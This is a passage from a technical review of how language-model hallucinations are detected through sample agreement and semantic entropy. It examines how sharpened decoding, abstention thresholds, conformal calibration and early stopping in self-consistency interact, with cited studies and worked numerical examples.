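The explanation works less well elsewhere. On the financial summaries, Von Neumann entropy scored 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini, 0.496 with GPT-5.1 and 0.306 with Llama. Pawar and colleagues varied the clustering threshold from 0.80 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1-mini, and none of their four entropy scores rose above 0.508 on the summaries. On the cheques, a different threshold raised the best of the four from 0.563 to 0.644. So the cheque results depend partly on the clustering threshold, while on the summaries GPT-4.1-mini either repeated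 its errors or varied in ways that whole-text similarity could not detect.

### What token probabilities added

The probabilities that the model gave to its tokens can still differ between questions when all answers share one meaning. TopK, a score that Pawar and colleagues propose, uses these probabilities without any training labels:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{\ell}_i)$$

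Here $H_i$ is the average entropy over the few most likely tokens at each step of answer $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the average log-probability of that answer's tokens. The first term measures uncertainty within answers, and the second measures how much confidence varies between them.

Two further methods, Gated and Stacked, train a classifier on labelled examples. Gated uses semantic entropy when there are several clusters, and a classifier based on token probabilities when there is only one. Stacked gives a classifier both semantic entropy and token probabilities for every question. The table shows AUROC with GPT-5.4, using the versions of Gated and Stacked built on the corrected entropy estimate.

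| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.611 | 0.713 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.611 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.409 | 0.516 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.435 | 0.725 |
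| Cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.802 |

TopK did better than semantic entropy on all seven benchmarks, though only slightly on AmbigQA. However, GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate token per step, which makes the first term of TopK zero, so these scores come entirely from the variation in confidence between answers. Ten answers that matched word for word would have no such variation, so TopK would be zero, as semantic entropy would. With one candidate per step, TopK can detect errors when the samples share a meaning but differ in wording, but sharpening can remove those differences too.

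With other models, the interface returned up to five candidates, which helped when the answer depended on a single date or amount. For GPT-4.1-mini on the finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721.

Token probabilities also failed on many single-cluster cases. In these cases, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers scored below the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected from an uninformative score. Some errors are therefore both consistent in meaning and confident at the token level, and none of these signals detects them reliably.

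Across the 26 combinations of model and benchmark that allowed a comparison, Stacked had or shared the highest AUROC in 11 and was within 0.05 of the highest in 20. Not all of its good results are evidence of better uncertainty estimates. On SQuAD with GPT-4.1-mini, it scored about 0.76, but answer length was the strongest predictor, which may reflect this task's format. On AmbigQA with the same model, it scored between 0.53 and 0.56, below semantic entropy's 0.63.

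All of these comparisons are imprecise. The benchmarks have between 154 and 200 usable questions each, except the long-document set, which has 30. On every benchmark, the leading method's 95% interval overlaps at least one other method's.

The intervals don't account for the effect of generating new answers, which can be large. TopK scored 0.610 on GPT-4.1-mini's financial summaries, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.70, but only 0.309 when Pawar and colleagues ran the same model again. Semantic entropy's interval on the same summaries, from 0.50 to 0.51, is narrow because nearly all the scores are tied, not because the measurement is precise.

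### More disagreement without better detection

If sharpening were the main reason samples agree, a higher temperature should both reduce the share of cases where all samples fall into one cluster and improve detection. Pawar and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. Higher temperatures generally reduced the share of single-cluster cases but did not consistently raise detection AUROC.

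HotpotQA came closest to the expected pattern. As the temperature rose, its share of single-cluster cases fell from 89% to 79%, and the average AUROC of the Stacked classifiers increased from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, the same classifiers' AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5, at 0.700, and fell to 0.461 at 1.2. The share of single-cluster cases was also highest at 0.5. Much of the disagreement at higher temperatures on ambiguous questions probably comes from valid alternative answers, which would cause false alarms.

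The ten-point fall on HotpotQA roughly indicates how much of the agreement depends on temperature in this range. Almost four in five questions still had a single cluster at the end of the range. However, these figures count right and wrong answers together, so they do not give the share of errors that changed from agreement to disagreement. Right answers that stay in one cluster are what a detector needs.

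Drawing more samples did not solve the problem either. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 per question, and ten gave the highest average AUROC over the six text benchmarks. If most missed errors had alternative answers just rare enough for ten samples to miss, drawing more than ten would probably have raised the AUROC. However, the datasets are small, so noise could have hidden a modest gain.

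### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat an error because it never learned the right answer, or because it learned the answer but still confidently gives another. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied the second possibility in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Simhi and colleagues count the model as knowing the answer to a question if it answers six times and every answer matches the reference. It answers once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, after seeing three example questions with answers. The model met this standard on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of those from Natural Questions.

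When the same questions followed a different introduction, such as a request for help with a tricky question or an instruction to be accurate, 4% to 6% of the known answers became wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

The test uses mildly sharpened samples, which makes it easier to pass. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and one wrong answer 0.3 would get all five samples right 17% of the time at temperature 1 and 43% of the time at temperature 0.5. The effect was probably limited, because classifications made with different temperatures, prompts and numbers of samples agreed on average 92% to 94% of the time in a check on 1,000 questions.

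Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain by this threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. With semantic entropy, the share for Mistral was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions. For the instruction-tuned version, it was 23% on TriviaQA and 31% on Natural Questions.

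The 9% to 43% range covers only errors on questions where the model knew the answer but got it wrong after a new introduction. On TriviaQA, Llama made such errors on roughly 3% of questions, while it failed to give the right answer in any of six attempts on 31%. The threshold also allows some disagreement, so an error counted as certain may still have answers in more than one cluster.

Confident errors also don't seem to be due to chance alone. The errors that counted as certain under one introduction overlapped with those under another far more than random subsets of errors did. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was 18%, compared with 6% for random subsets of the same size.

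In the study's one direct comparison of temperatures, Simhi and colleagues repeated the semantic entropy measurement on Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 and found more high-certainty hallucinations than at 1. Sharpening therefore made some uncertain errors certain, while others were already certain without it. The comparison appears only as a plot of cumulative distributions, without the size of each group. Sharpening also makes right answers look more certain, so an increase in high-certainty errors does not by itself show that detection became worse.

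### Errors that survive fifteen samples

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines repeated errors more strictly, calling a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 further samples have the same meaning as it. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

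This contrast follows largely from the definition. If the samples used to select the errors also produced the entropy scores, every selected error would score zero and the AUROC could not exceed 0.5. The finding about model size is more informative. In Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which disagreement between samples does not reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

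However, Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, so their category mixes the two causes. If the model gives a wrong answer probability 0.9 and the right one 0.1, all 15 samples would repeat the error 83% of the time at temperature 0.5, but only 21% of the time at temperature 1. Larger models might make more errors that sampling at temperature 1 would reveal but mild sharpening hides. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 would show whether the trend with model size remains.

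Self-consistent errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore built a detector that combines the answering model's internal states with those of a second model reading the same answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866. A second model can therefore provide information that is missing from the first model's repeated answers.

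### Measuring the two shares

An experiment could divide the errors between decoder and model by grading one fixed answer per question, then drawing measurement samples for the same question both at temperature 1 without truncation and at the sharpened setting. Counting the wrong answers in each combination of agreement and disagreement across the two settings would fill in the table at the start of this section. The sweep by Pawar and colleagues includes most of what this experiment needs, but the shares they report for each temperature combine right and wrong answers.

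Chance alone would move some questions between cells. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9, there is a 23% chance that ten samples at temperature 1 all agree and a second ten do not. A second set of samples at temperature 1 would show how many questions to expect to move without any change of decoder. For a subset of questions, a hundred or more samples could then distinguish an alternative answer with probability 0.1 from one with probability 0.01.

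The experiment would also need to check the clustering, ideally by having people compare the facts in answers that the software has grouped together. Otherwise, it would count wrong answers with different figures as model-hidden errors whenever the software grouped them together. The same table for correct answers is just as important, because a higher temperature is only useful if it reveals disagreement on wrong answers more often than it creates disagreement on correct ones.

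### Why changing the decoder recovers only one group

If the alternatives to a wrong answer are missing from the samples because of sharpened decoding, sampling at temperature 1 brings them back. This doesn't help when the model itself gives the alternatives so little probability that they don't show up even at temperature 1.

Raising the temperature above 1 can make samples disagree more often, but it does so whether the leading answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.99 on two questions and is right on only one. At $T = 2$, that probability falls to 0.91 on both questions, and the chance that ten samples disagree rises from about 10% to 62%. A decoder that uses only these probabilities produces the same distribution of samples for both questions, so changing the temperature doesn't help distinguish the error from the correct answer.

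Real questions seldom match so exactly. If the leading answer had probability 0.97 when wrong and 0.999 when right, enough samples would separate the two cases, so the model-hidden group has no sharp boundary. Within that group, a detector needs information other than the answer probabilities for that prompt. For the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, another prompt could provide it, since the same model answers each of those questions correctly when prompted differently.

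## What happens to a system that abstains when its samples disagree?

When sharpened decoding makes samples disagree less, a system that abstains on disagreement gives users answers where it would otherwise have abstained. For example, a system might draw ten samples, give the most common answer if at least eight agree, and abstain otherwise. If the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the Sotorasib example, this system answers about 17% of the time at $T = 1$, 62% at $T = 0.5$ and 99.7% at $T = 0.2$.

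The effect on a whole service depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the service receives 1,000 questions. On 600 of them, the model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05. On the other 400, it has the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 split. Suppose too that these probabilities are accurate, so an answer with a probability of 0.6 is right 60% of the time.

| Temperature | Abstention rate | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Error among answered questions |
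|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 604 | 57 | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 720 | 130 | 15.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 809 | 190 | 19.0% |

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the share of questions a system answers and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises coverage from 66% to 99.9% and more than doubles the selective risk. Of the 338 extra answers, 205 are right and 133 are wrong. That might be acceptable in a quiz app, but not to a developer who added the abstention rule to keep errors below 10%.

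A dashboard that tracks only abstentions would show them falling from 34% to almost zero, which would make the model look more capable. The share of all questions answered correctly would also rise, from 60% to 81%. Someone would have to grade a sample of the answers users received to detect the higher selective risk.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured agreement and accuracy at different temperatures on real forecasting questions. Agreement between samples fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, while the accuracy of single answers stayed near 37% up to about 1.6. A system with a fixed agreement threshold would probably have answered more questions at the low temperatures, although those answers were no more accurate.

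### Resetting the threshold

So far the threshold has stayed at eight while the temperature changed. A developer who notices the problem could choose a new threshold using samples drawn at the low temperature. The table gives coverage and selective risk for the same 1,000 questions under each rule.

| Samples that must agree | Coverage at $T = 1$ | Selective risk at $T = 1$ | Coverage at $T = 0.2$ | Selective risk at $T = 0.2$ |
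|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 87% | 16.6% | 100% | 19.0% |
| 7 of 10 | 76% | 12.4% | 100% | 19.0% |
| 8 of 10 | 66% | 8.6% | 99.9% | 19.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 57% | 6.2% | 99% | 18.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 36% | 5.2% | 89% | 16.5% |

At $T = 1$, the developer can lower the selective risk from 17% to as little as 5% by accepting lower coverage. At $T = 0.2$, most thresholds have the same effect, and even the strictest, which requires all ten samples to agree, leaves a risk of 16.5%. The only stricter option is to abstain on every question. At $T = 0.1$, even the ten-out-of-ten threshold does little, because 99% of the uncertain questions pass it.

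The strictest rule at $T = 0.2$ performs about as well as the six-of-ten rule at $T = 1$. Someone content with a risk of 16% or 17% therefore loses nothing by sharpening, as long as they reset the threshold. The damage falls on people with strict targets, who are the likeliest to have wanted an abstention rule. (No threshold at either temperature gets below 5%, because the model is wrong on 5% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 0.95.)

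Phillips and colleagues found a floor of this kind in real models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned thresholds on one set of questions and measured the error rate on another. For Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% without abstaining on nearly everything. When they tuned a threshold for a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above that target. They attribute this to confidently wrong answers. They did not compare temperatures, but tied scores limit the choice of thresholds in the same way whether the model or the decoder causes the ties.

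The problem can occur even when AUROC is good. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen3-4B, yet many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero. Semantic entropy ranked the remaining questions well enough to keep the AUROC high, but someone who wants to answer only the safest questions has to choose among those tied at zero.

Ties are a bigger problem with few samples, especially when there are few possible answers. *SCOPE* (2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two responses, with five votes per pair at a temperature of 0.7. The majority must be three, four or five votes, so agreement has only three possible values. Voting made the judgements more accurate, but in five of six comparisons the AUROC of agreement was no better than chance.

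### Decoders that adjust to each question

An entropy-minimising decoder has no single temperature, so a developer cannot reset the threshold to match one. With EM-INF at a floor of 0.5 and the step size used earlier, a system using the eight-of-ten rule answers 92% of the uncertain questions, up from 17%. It still answers 99% of the confident ones, whose entropy was already below the floor. With a floor of 0.1, it answers more than 99.9% of both kinds.

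A developer can still choose a threshold using samples from the same decoder, since the adjustment is part of computing the score. But the agreement rate now means something different for each question. Eight samples might match because the model already gave one answer a high probability, or because the decoder heavily sharpened a more even distribution. Resetting the threshold achieves almost nothing with the lower floor, which left the earlier detector no better than chance.

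Settings can also vary for reasons unrelated to the question, for example when a service lets users choose the temperature or switches to a compressed model at busy times. The component that decides whether to abstain may not have access to the setting that produced the samples.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Picking the threshold that worked best on past questions gives no assurance about new ones. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, supply one with conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques that turn a set of graded examples into a bound on future errors. Their method needs $n$ calibration questions with known answers. For each question it computes a score, such as the number of samples that match the proposed answer, and the system abstains if the score is below a threshold $\lambda$. Let $W(\lambda)$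 be the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at that threshold. For a target $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The chance that the system answers a new question wrongly is then at most $\alpha$, on average over calibration sets and new questions. This holds even if the model or the score is poor. An abstention does not count as an error, so a system that never answers meets any target.

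The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the probability of the data. If we had the graded results for all $n + 1$ questions, we could choose the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most a share $\alpha$ of them wrongly. The new question is equally likely to be any of the $n + 1$, so its chance of getting a wrong answer would be at most $\alpha$. In practice the new question hasn't been graded, so the formula adds 1 to $W(\lambda)$ to count it as an error. This can raise the threshold but never lower it, and a higher threshold never adds wrong answers.

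The guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is lower than the selective risk whenever the system abstains on some of them. In the example at $T = 1$, the eight-of-ten rule gives 57 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If 1,000 calibration questions match these expected counts, the formula gives $58/1001$, or 5.8%, so the rule meets a target of 6%. The seven-of-ten rule gives 94 wrong answers and fails. The method therefore selects the eight-of-ten rule, which has a selective risk of 8.6%.

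Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro. The model gave one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at 0.9, and judged how many of the ten matched the first. On a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, with a target of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 6.5% of the test questions wrongly and abstained on 11%. When the score was the answer's log-probability instead of the number of matches, it got 8.4% wrong and abstained on 22%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well.

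*Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies the same kind of calibration to self-consistency. The system takes a vote over several reasoning paths and abstains if the vote's confidence falls below a threshold, which is set to limit how often the system is confidently wrong.

### What a changed decoder does to the guarantee

The proof requires the scores to be exchangeable as well as the questions, and the scores depend on the decoder. If the calibration samples came from $T = 1$ and the new ones come from $T = 0.2$, a high score is more likely on the new question than on the old ones, so the scores are not exchangeable and the proof no longer applies. With the same eight-of-ten rule that met the 6% target at $T = 1$, the system now answers 19% of all questions wrongly.

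*COFT* (2026), which applies conformal methods to reduce bias in written reasoning, explicitly requires calibration text to come from the same decoding settings as the text at test time. Anyone who changes those settings must recalibrate or correct for the shift.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran the most direct test in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They studied prediction sets, which list several candidate answers and should contain the right one with a chosen probability, called coverage. In their main experiments, each set includes every option whose probability is high enough. They calibrated these sets under twelve combinations of temperature and numerical precision, for eight models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

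On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, the deployed models ran at a fixed temperature of 0.5 and 4-bit precision. Calibrating at the same settings produced answer sets that contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. Calibrating the same models on the same type of question at the other eleven combinations of temperature and precision lowered the average to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%.

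Sharpening can remove the right answer from the prediction set, as in the Sotorasib example. Suppose calibration at $T = 1$ gives a rule that includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. At $T = 1$, the set contains G12D at 0.6 and the right answer, G12C, at 0.3. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of G12C drops to 0.196, so the same rule leaves only the wrong answer in the set.

Most of the failures occurred at low temperatures, and coarser precision made them worse. However, the same mismatch caused a severe shortfall for one model and dataset but a mild one, or even overly cautious sets, for others. An abstention rule can also be too cautious. If a developer sets a ten-of-ten threshold at $T = 0.2$ and then raises the temperature to 1, the system answers only 36% of the questions and gets about 2% of all questions wrong. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested label probabilities, not agreement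 between samples, so their figures show that a mismatch can be serious but don't measure how serious it is for the rules discussed here.

Recalibrating at the new temperature restores the guarantee but not the lost information about which questions the model is likely to get wrong. At $T = 0.2$, even answering only when all ten samples agree gives 148 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so the only threshold that meets a 6% target makes the system abstain on every question.

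A developer could avoid abstaining on every question by answering a randomly chosen 40% of those on which all ten samples agree. This would reduce wrong answers to about 59 per 1,000 questions and meet the target. But coverage would be 36% and the selective risk would still be 16.5%, compared with 66% and 8.6% at $T = 1$. Both systems would meet the target, but the sharpened one would give only 298 right answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 604 at $T = 1$.

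Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also propose a finer score, the expected match count, which uses the model's probabilities for each possible number of matches and so can take fractional values. It would break many ties without random choice. But if all ten samples are the same text, any remaining differences in score reflect the probability the model assigns to the texts matching, which may have little to do with whether they are correct.

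When a system's settings can change without being observed, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate at every possible setting and use the most cautious threshold, which keeps the guarantee at each setting. In the example, a service with a 6% target that might run at either $T = 1$ or $T = 0.2$ would have to abstain on everything, because that is the only valid rule at $T = 0.2$. Finding out which setting is in use would be much more useful.

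Some certificates cover a whole system instead of single questions. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) samples each calibration question repeatedly and has a person check the most common answer. The reliability level is the number of right answers divided by $n + 1$, where $n$ is the number of calibration questions. It was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics. Because this level depends on which answer is most common and not on how large its lead is, sharpening should affect it less than it affects an agreement threshold.

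The same method produces prediction sets, which include less common answers when a question is hard, but only answers that appear among the samples. On the Sotorasib question, G12C appears at least once in ten samples 97% of the time at $T = 1$, but only 26% of the time at $T = 0.2$. When the system never produces an acceptable answer to a question, Mouzouni treats this as a limit of the system. A sharpened decoder would cause some of these failures on questions the model could have answered.

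### The vote becomes the greedy answer

Many systems use agreement to choose an answer as well as to decide whether to abstain. As the temperature approaches 0, a majority vote over any number of samples returns the greedy answer. This does no harm when the model makes a single choice and one option is clearly the most likely, because that option is the most likely at every temperature. But in longer problems, many different solutions can lead to the same final answer, and a vote over varied samples adds up their probabilities, which greedy decoding cannot do.

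In *Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), voting over 64 samples at a temperature of 0.5 raised GPT-4's accuracy on competition mathematics from 50.4% with greedy decoding to 60.3%, and GPT-3.5's from 35.5% to 50.0%. Voting over 64 identical greedy samples would give no improvement over a single greedy answer, even though the system would still have to generate 64 solutions.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) measured accuracy between these extremes, raising the temperature in steps of 0.1. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but the vote over many samples became more accurate. The best temperature for voting was often near 1 with many samples and lower with fewer. A developer who picks a temperature by testing single answers will therefore tend to set it too low for voting.

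### Agreement ends the search early

Forty samples are expensive, so several methods stop once the outcome looks settled. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, check after every sample how likely the leading answer is to be truly ahead of the runner-up. If the two have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, they model the runner-up's share $p$ of the two answers' combined probability with a Beta distribution, and stop when

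$$\frac{\int_0^{0.5} p^{v_2}(1-p)^{v_1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{v_2}(1-p)^{v_1}\,dp} > 0.95$$

When every sample so far agrees, $v_2$ is zero and the left side equals $1 - 0.5^{v_1+1}$. This is 0.938 after three samples and 0.969 after four, so sampling stops after four matching answers. On the Sotorasib question, the first four samples agree 14% of the time at $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.2$.

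Li and colleagues use a simpler rule, which is to draw samples in windows of five or eight and stop when all the answers in one window match. They give the chance of stopping at a given window of size $w$ as $\sum_i p_i^w$. With windows of five and at most 40 samples, the Sotorasib question would take on average 30 samples at $T = 1$ and about 6 at $T = 0.2$. The 80% drop in samples would look like another improvement on the dashboard, but the system would nearly always return the wrong answer.

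Both methods work well at their intended task of matching the full vote with fewer samples. At a temperature of 0.7, Aggarwal and colleagues cut the average number of samples for GPT-3.5 from 40 to 10, while accuracy went from 76.4% to 76.2%. Li and colleagues cut GPT-4's samples on grade-school mathematics from 40 to 8 with no loss of accuracy, and they report consistent reductions across temperatures. But a rule that reproduces the vote also reproduces its errors. Mouzouni makes the related point that when the most common answer is wrong, more samples only make it look more certain.

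Early stopping can hide disagreement even without sharpening if a system reuses the same samples to decide whether to abstain. Li and colleagues' algorithm checks each window of samples for agreement and stops at the first unanimous one. Only that window's votes count, so the agreement rate is always 1 when sampling stops early. Over eight windows at $T = 1$, the Sotorasib question has a 49% chance of producing a unanimous window. An abstention rule that requires 80% agreement would therefore let the answer through about half the time, compared with 17% for ten samples drawn in full.

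*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes other stopping rules that use more than the answer counts. One weights each answer by the token probabilities of its reasoning, and another uses a trained network to score the quality of each reasoning path. These rules might catch some answers that agree despite poor reasoning, but they could still score only the paths that sharpened decoding produces.

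Early agreement can also mislead within a single piece of reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) asked models for their current answer at points along the way, and simulated stopping as soon as three answers in a row agreed and the model was confident in them. This rule stopped 1,477 of 1,500 attempts, and only 50.5% of the answers were right. When the same attempts ran to completion, 90.7% were right. Successive answers from one line of reasoning are far from independent, so this result can't tell us how much accuracy would be lost with separate samples.

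### Evidence from content moderation

The evidence closest to deployment comes from Meta. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether content breaks a policy, using three tasks built from the company's production data. The model reasons in writing before giving a label, and the system compares the probability of a violation with a threshold.

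The label probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, because the written reasoning had usually already stated the conclusion. Moving the threshold between those extremes changed very little, much as in the table for $T = 0.2$. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled several reasoning traces $r$ for each item $q$ and averaged the probability of the label $y$ over them:

$$P(y \mid q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(y \mid r_n, q)$$

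If each trace gives a probability near 0 or 1, this average is close to the share of traces that conclude there is a violation. It is almost an agreement rate, so it is informative only if the traces sometimes disagree. At temperature 0, the average would be as extreme as a single score.

The measure was recall at 90% precision, meaning the share of violations caught when nine in ten flagged items are violations. Temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best. Above 1.0, more outputs were malformed and performance fell. On one task, sampling at temperature 1 raised recall by 0.03 to 0.05 over a single output at temperature 0. A single sample at temperature 1 gained 0.03 and eight samples gained no more than that, so some of the improvement may not come from averaging. The noise is also large relative to the differences.

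This range fits other evidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* found that AUROC typically rose as the temperature increased from 0.1–0.3 towards 0.7, though the best temperature depended on the dataset. That sweep used a multi-sample confidence score rather than the agreement rate alone, so it supports the general pattern more than any particular threshold.

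None of these studies documents a production system that began giving more wrong answers because its temperature was lowered without changing its abstention rule. Doula and Mühlhäuser measured a closely related failure on benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues worked with production data but did not report a failure in a deployed system. None of the studies held an agreement threshold fixed, changed the temperature and graded the answers that met the threshold, although that experiment would need little more than the samples several of them already drew.

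## Can the answer be sharpened and the uncertainty measured on other samples?

A system can generate the answer it shows at a low temperature and draw separate samples at a higher one, using only those samples to decide whether to warn the user or abstain. Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy this way, so their results already apply to a system with two temperatures. They computed the entropy from samples drawn at temperature 1 and graded an answer generated at 0.1, which they treat as an estimate of the model's best answer.

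The service with 1,000 questions from the section on abstention shows why someone might want both a sharpened answer and an uncertainty estimate from other samples. If the service answers every question at $T = 0.1$, it gets about 810 right. If it shows a single sample at $T = 1$, it gets only about 727 right, because the sample is sometimes one of the less likely answers. If it shows the $T = 0.1$ answer only when at least eight of ten samples at $T = 1$ agree, it gives about 604 right answers and 57 wrong ones. The same rule let through 190 wrong answers when both the answers and the measurement samples came from $T = 0.2$.

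Real models may gain less from sharpening the answer. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of greedy decoding with the average accuracy of six samples on 12 combinations of model and reasoning benchmark. Greedy decoding was at least as accurate in 11 of them, but it never led by more than 2.8 percentage points. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p truncation at 0.9, so its lead over plain sampling at $T = 1$ would probably be larger.

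Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not particularly sensitive to the details of the sampling scheme. That is hard to reconcile with the temperature sweep by Cecere and colleagues, where choosing the measurement temperature at random lowered semantic entropy's AUROC by about five points on average compared with using the best one. A developer who measures uncertainty on separate samples therefore still has to choose their temperature well.

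### What the extra samples cost

Drawing ten samples to measure uncertainty and one answer to show takes eleven generations instead of one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that semantic entropy increases computation five- to tenfold and that this hinders adoption. Clustering the ten samples also requires entailment checks, two for each comparison, for a total of 18 if all the samples agree and up to 90 if they all differ. A small classifier can run these checks with little computation, but Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers.

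Longer texts take much more computation to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into factual claims, generated six questions per claim and sampled three answers to each question. A one-paragraph biography has about seven claims, so checking it takes roughly 130 short answers. Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, told the University of Oxford that the computation is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That seems right for a medical question but doubtful for a chatbot that recommends films.

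A system that already samples several answers for a majority vote needs much less extra computation, because it can raise the temperature of those samples and generate one more answer to show the user.

### When the samples support a different answer

Samples at $T = 1$ describe the model before sharpening, while the user gets an answer from the sharpened system. How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. To find out whether the system would produce the same answer again, the user should sample at the setting in use. On the Sotorasib question at $T = 0.1$, the system would output G12D 99.9% of the time, so near-perfect agreement among samples accurately reflects its consistency. But a user who wants to know whether G12D is right needs to know how probable the alternatives were before the decoder suppressed them, and samples at $T = 1$ are more useful for that.

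However, low entropy at $T = 1$ can be misleading if the shown answer isn't the one the samples agree on. Suppose a model has 17 wordings of the right answer, each with a probability of 0.05, and one wording of a wrong answer, with a probability of 0.15. Each wording starts with a different token, which determines the rest. At $T = 0.1$, the system shows the wrong answer more than 99.9% of the time, because its wording is the most likely one. At $T = 1$, all ten measurement samples give the right answer about 20% of the time. Semantic entropy is then zero, and the system shows a wrong answer with the highest possible confidence.

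The remedy is to compare the shown answer with one member of each cluster, using the same entailment test that formed the clusters. In this example, the shown answer falls outside the largest cluster 99% of the time, so the check nearly always catches the problem. A developer can also use the share of samples that match the shown answer as its confidence score, much as SelfCheckGPT does. The entropy or the match rate is still needed because an uncertain answer can pass the check. When the ten Sotorasib samples split 6, 3 and 1, the shown answer, G12D, passes because it belongs to the largest cluster, but the entropy of 0.898 and the match rate of 0.6 each show the uncertainty.

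For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues included the original claim among the answers whose entropy they measured. If a biography gives a birth year of 1950 and three new answers all say 1952, the entropy of the new answers alone is zero. Adding the original claim makes it a three-to-one split, with an entropy of 0.562 nats. The effect shrinks with more samples, and if ten new answers all say 1952, the entropy is only 0.305 nats. With ten samples, it is therefore safer to compare the original claim directly with the new answers.

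In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) object to using a separate greedy answer. They prefer to take the final answer from the highest-confidence cluster, so that the answer and its uncertainty come from the same distribution. In the example with 17 wordings, this would usually replace the wrong answer with the right one. They report that it also improves discrimination, the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Part of that gain may come from grading different answers rather than from a better uncertainty score.

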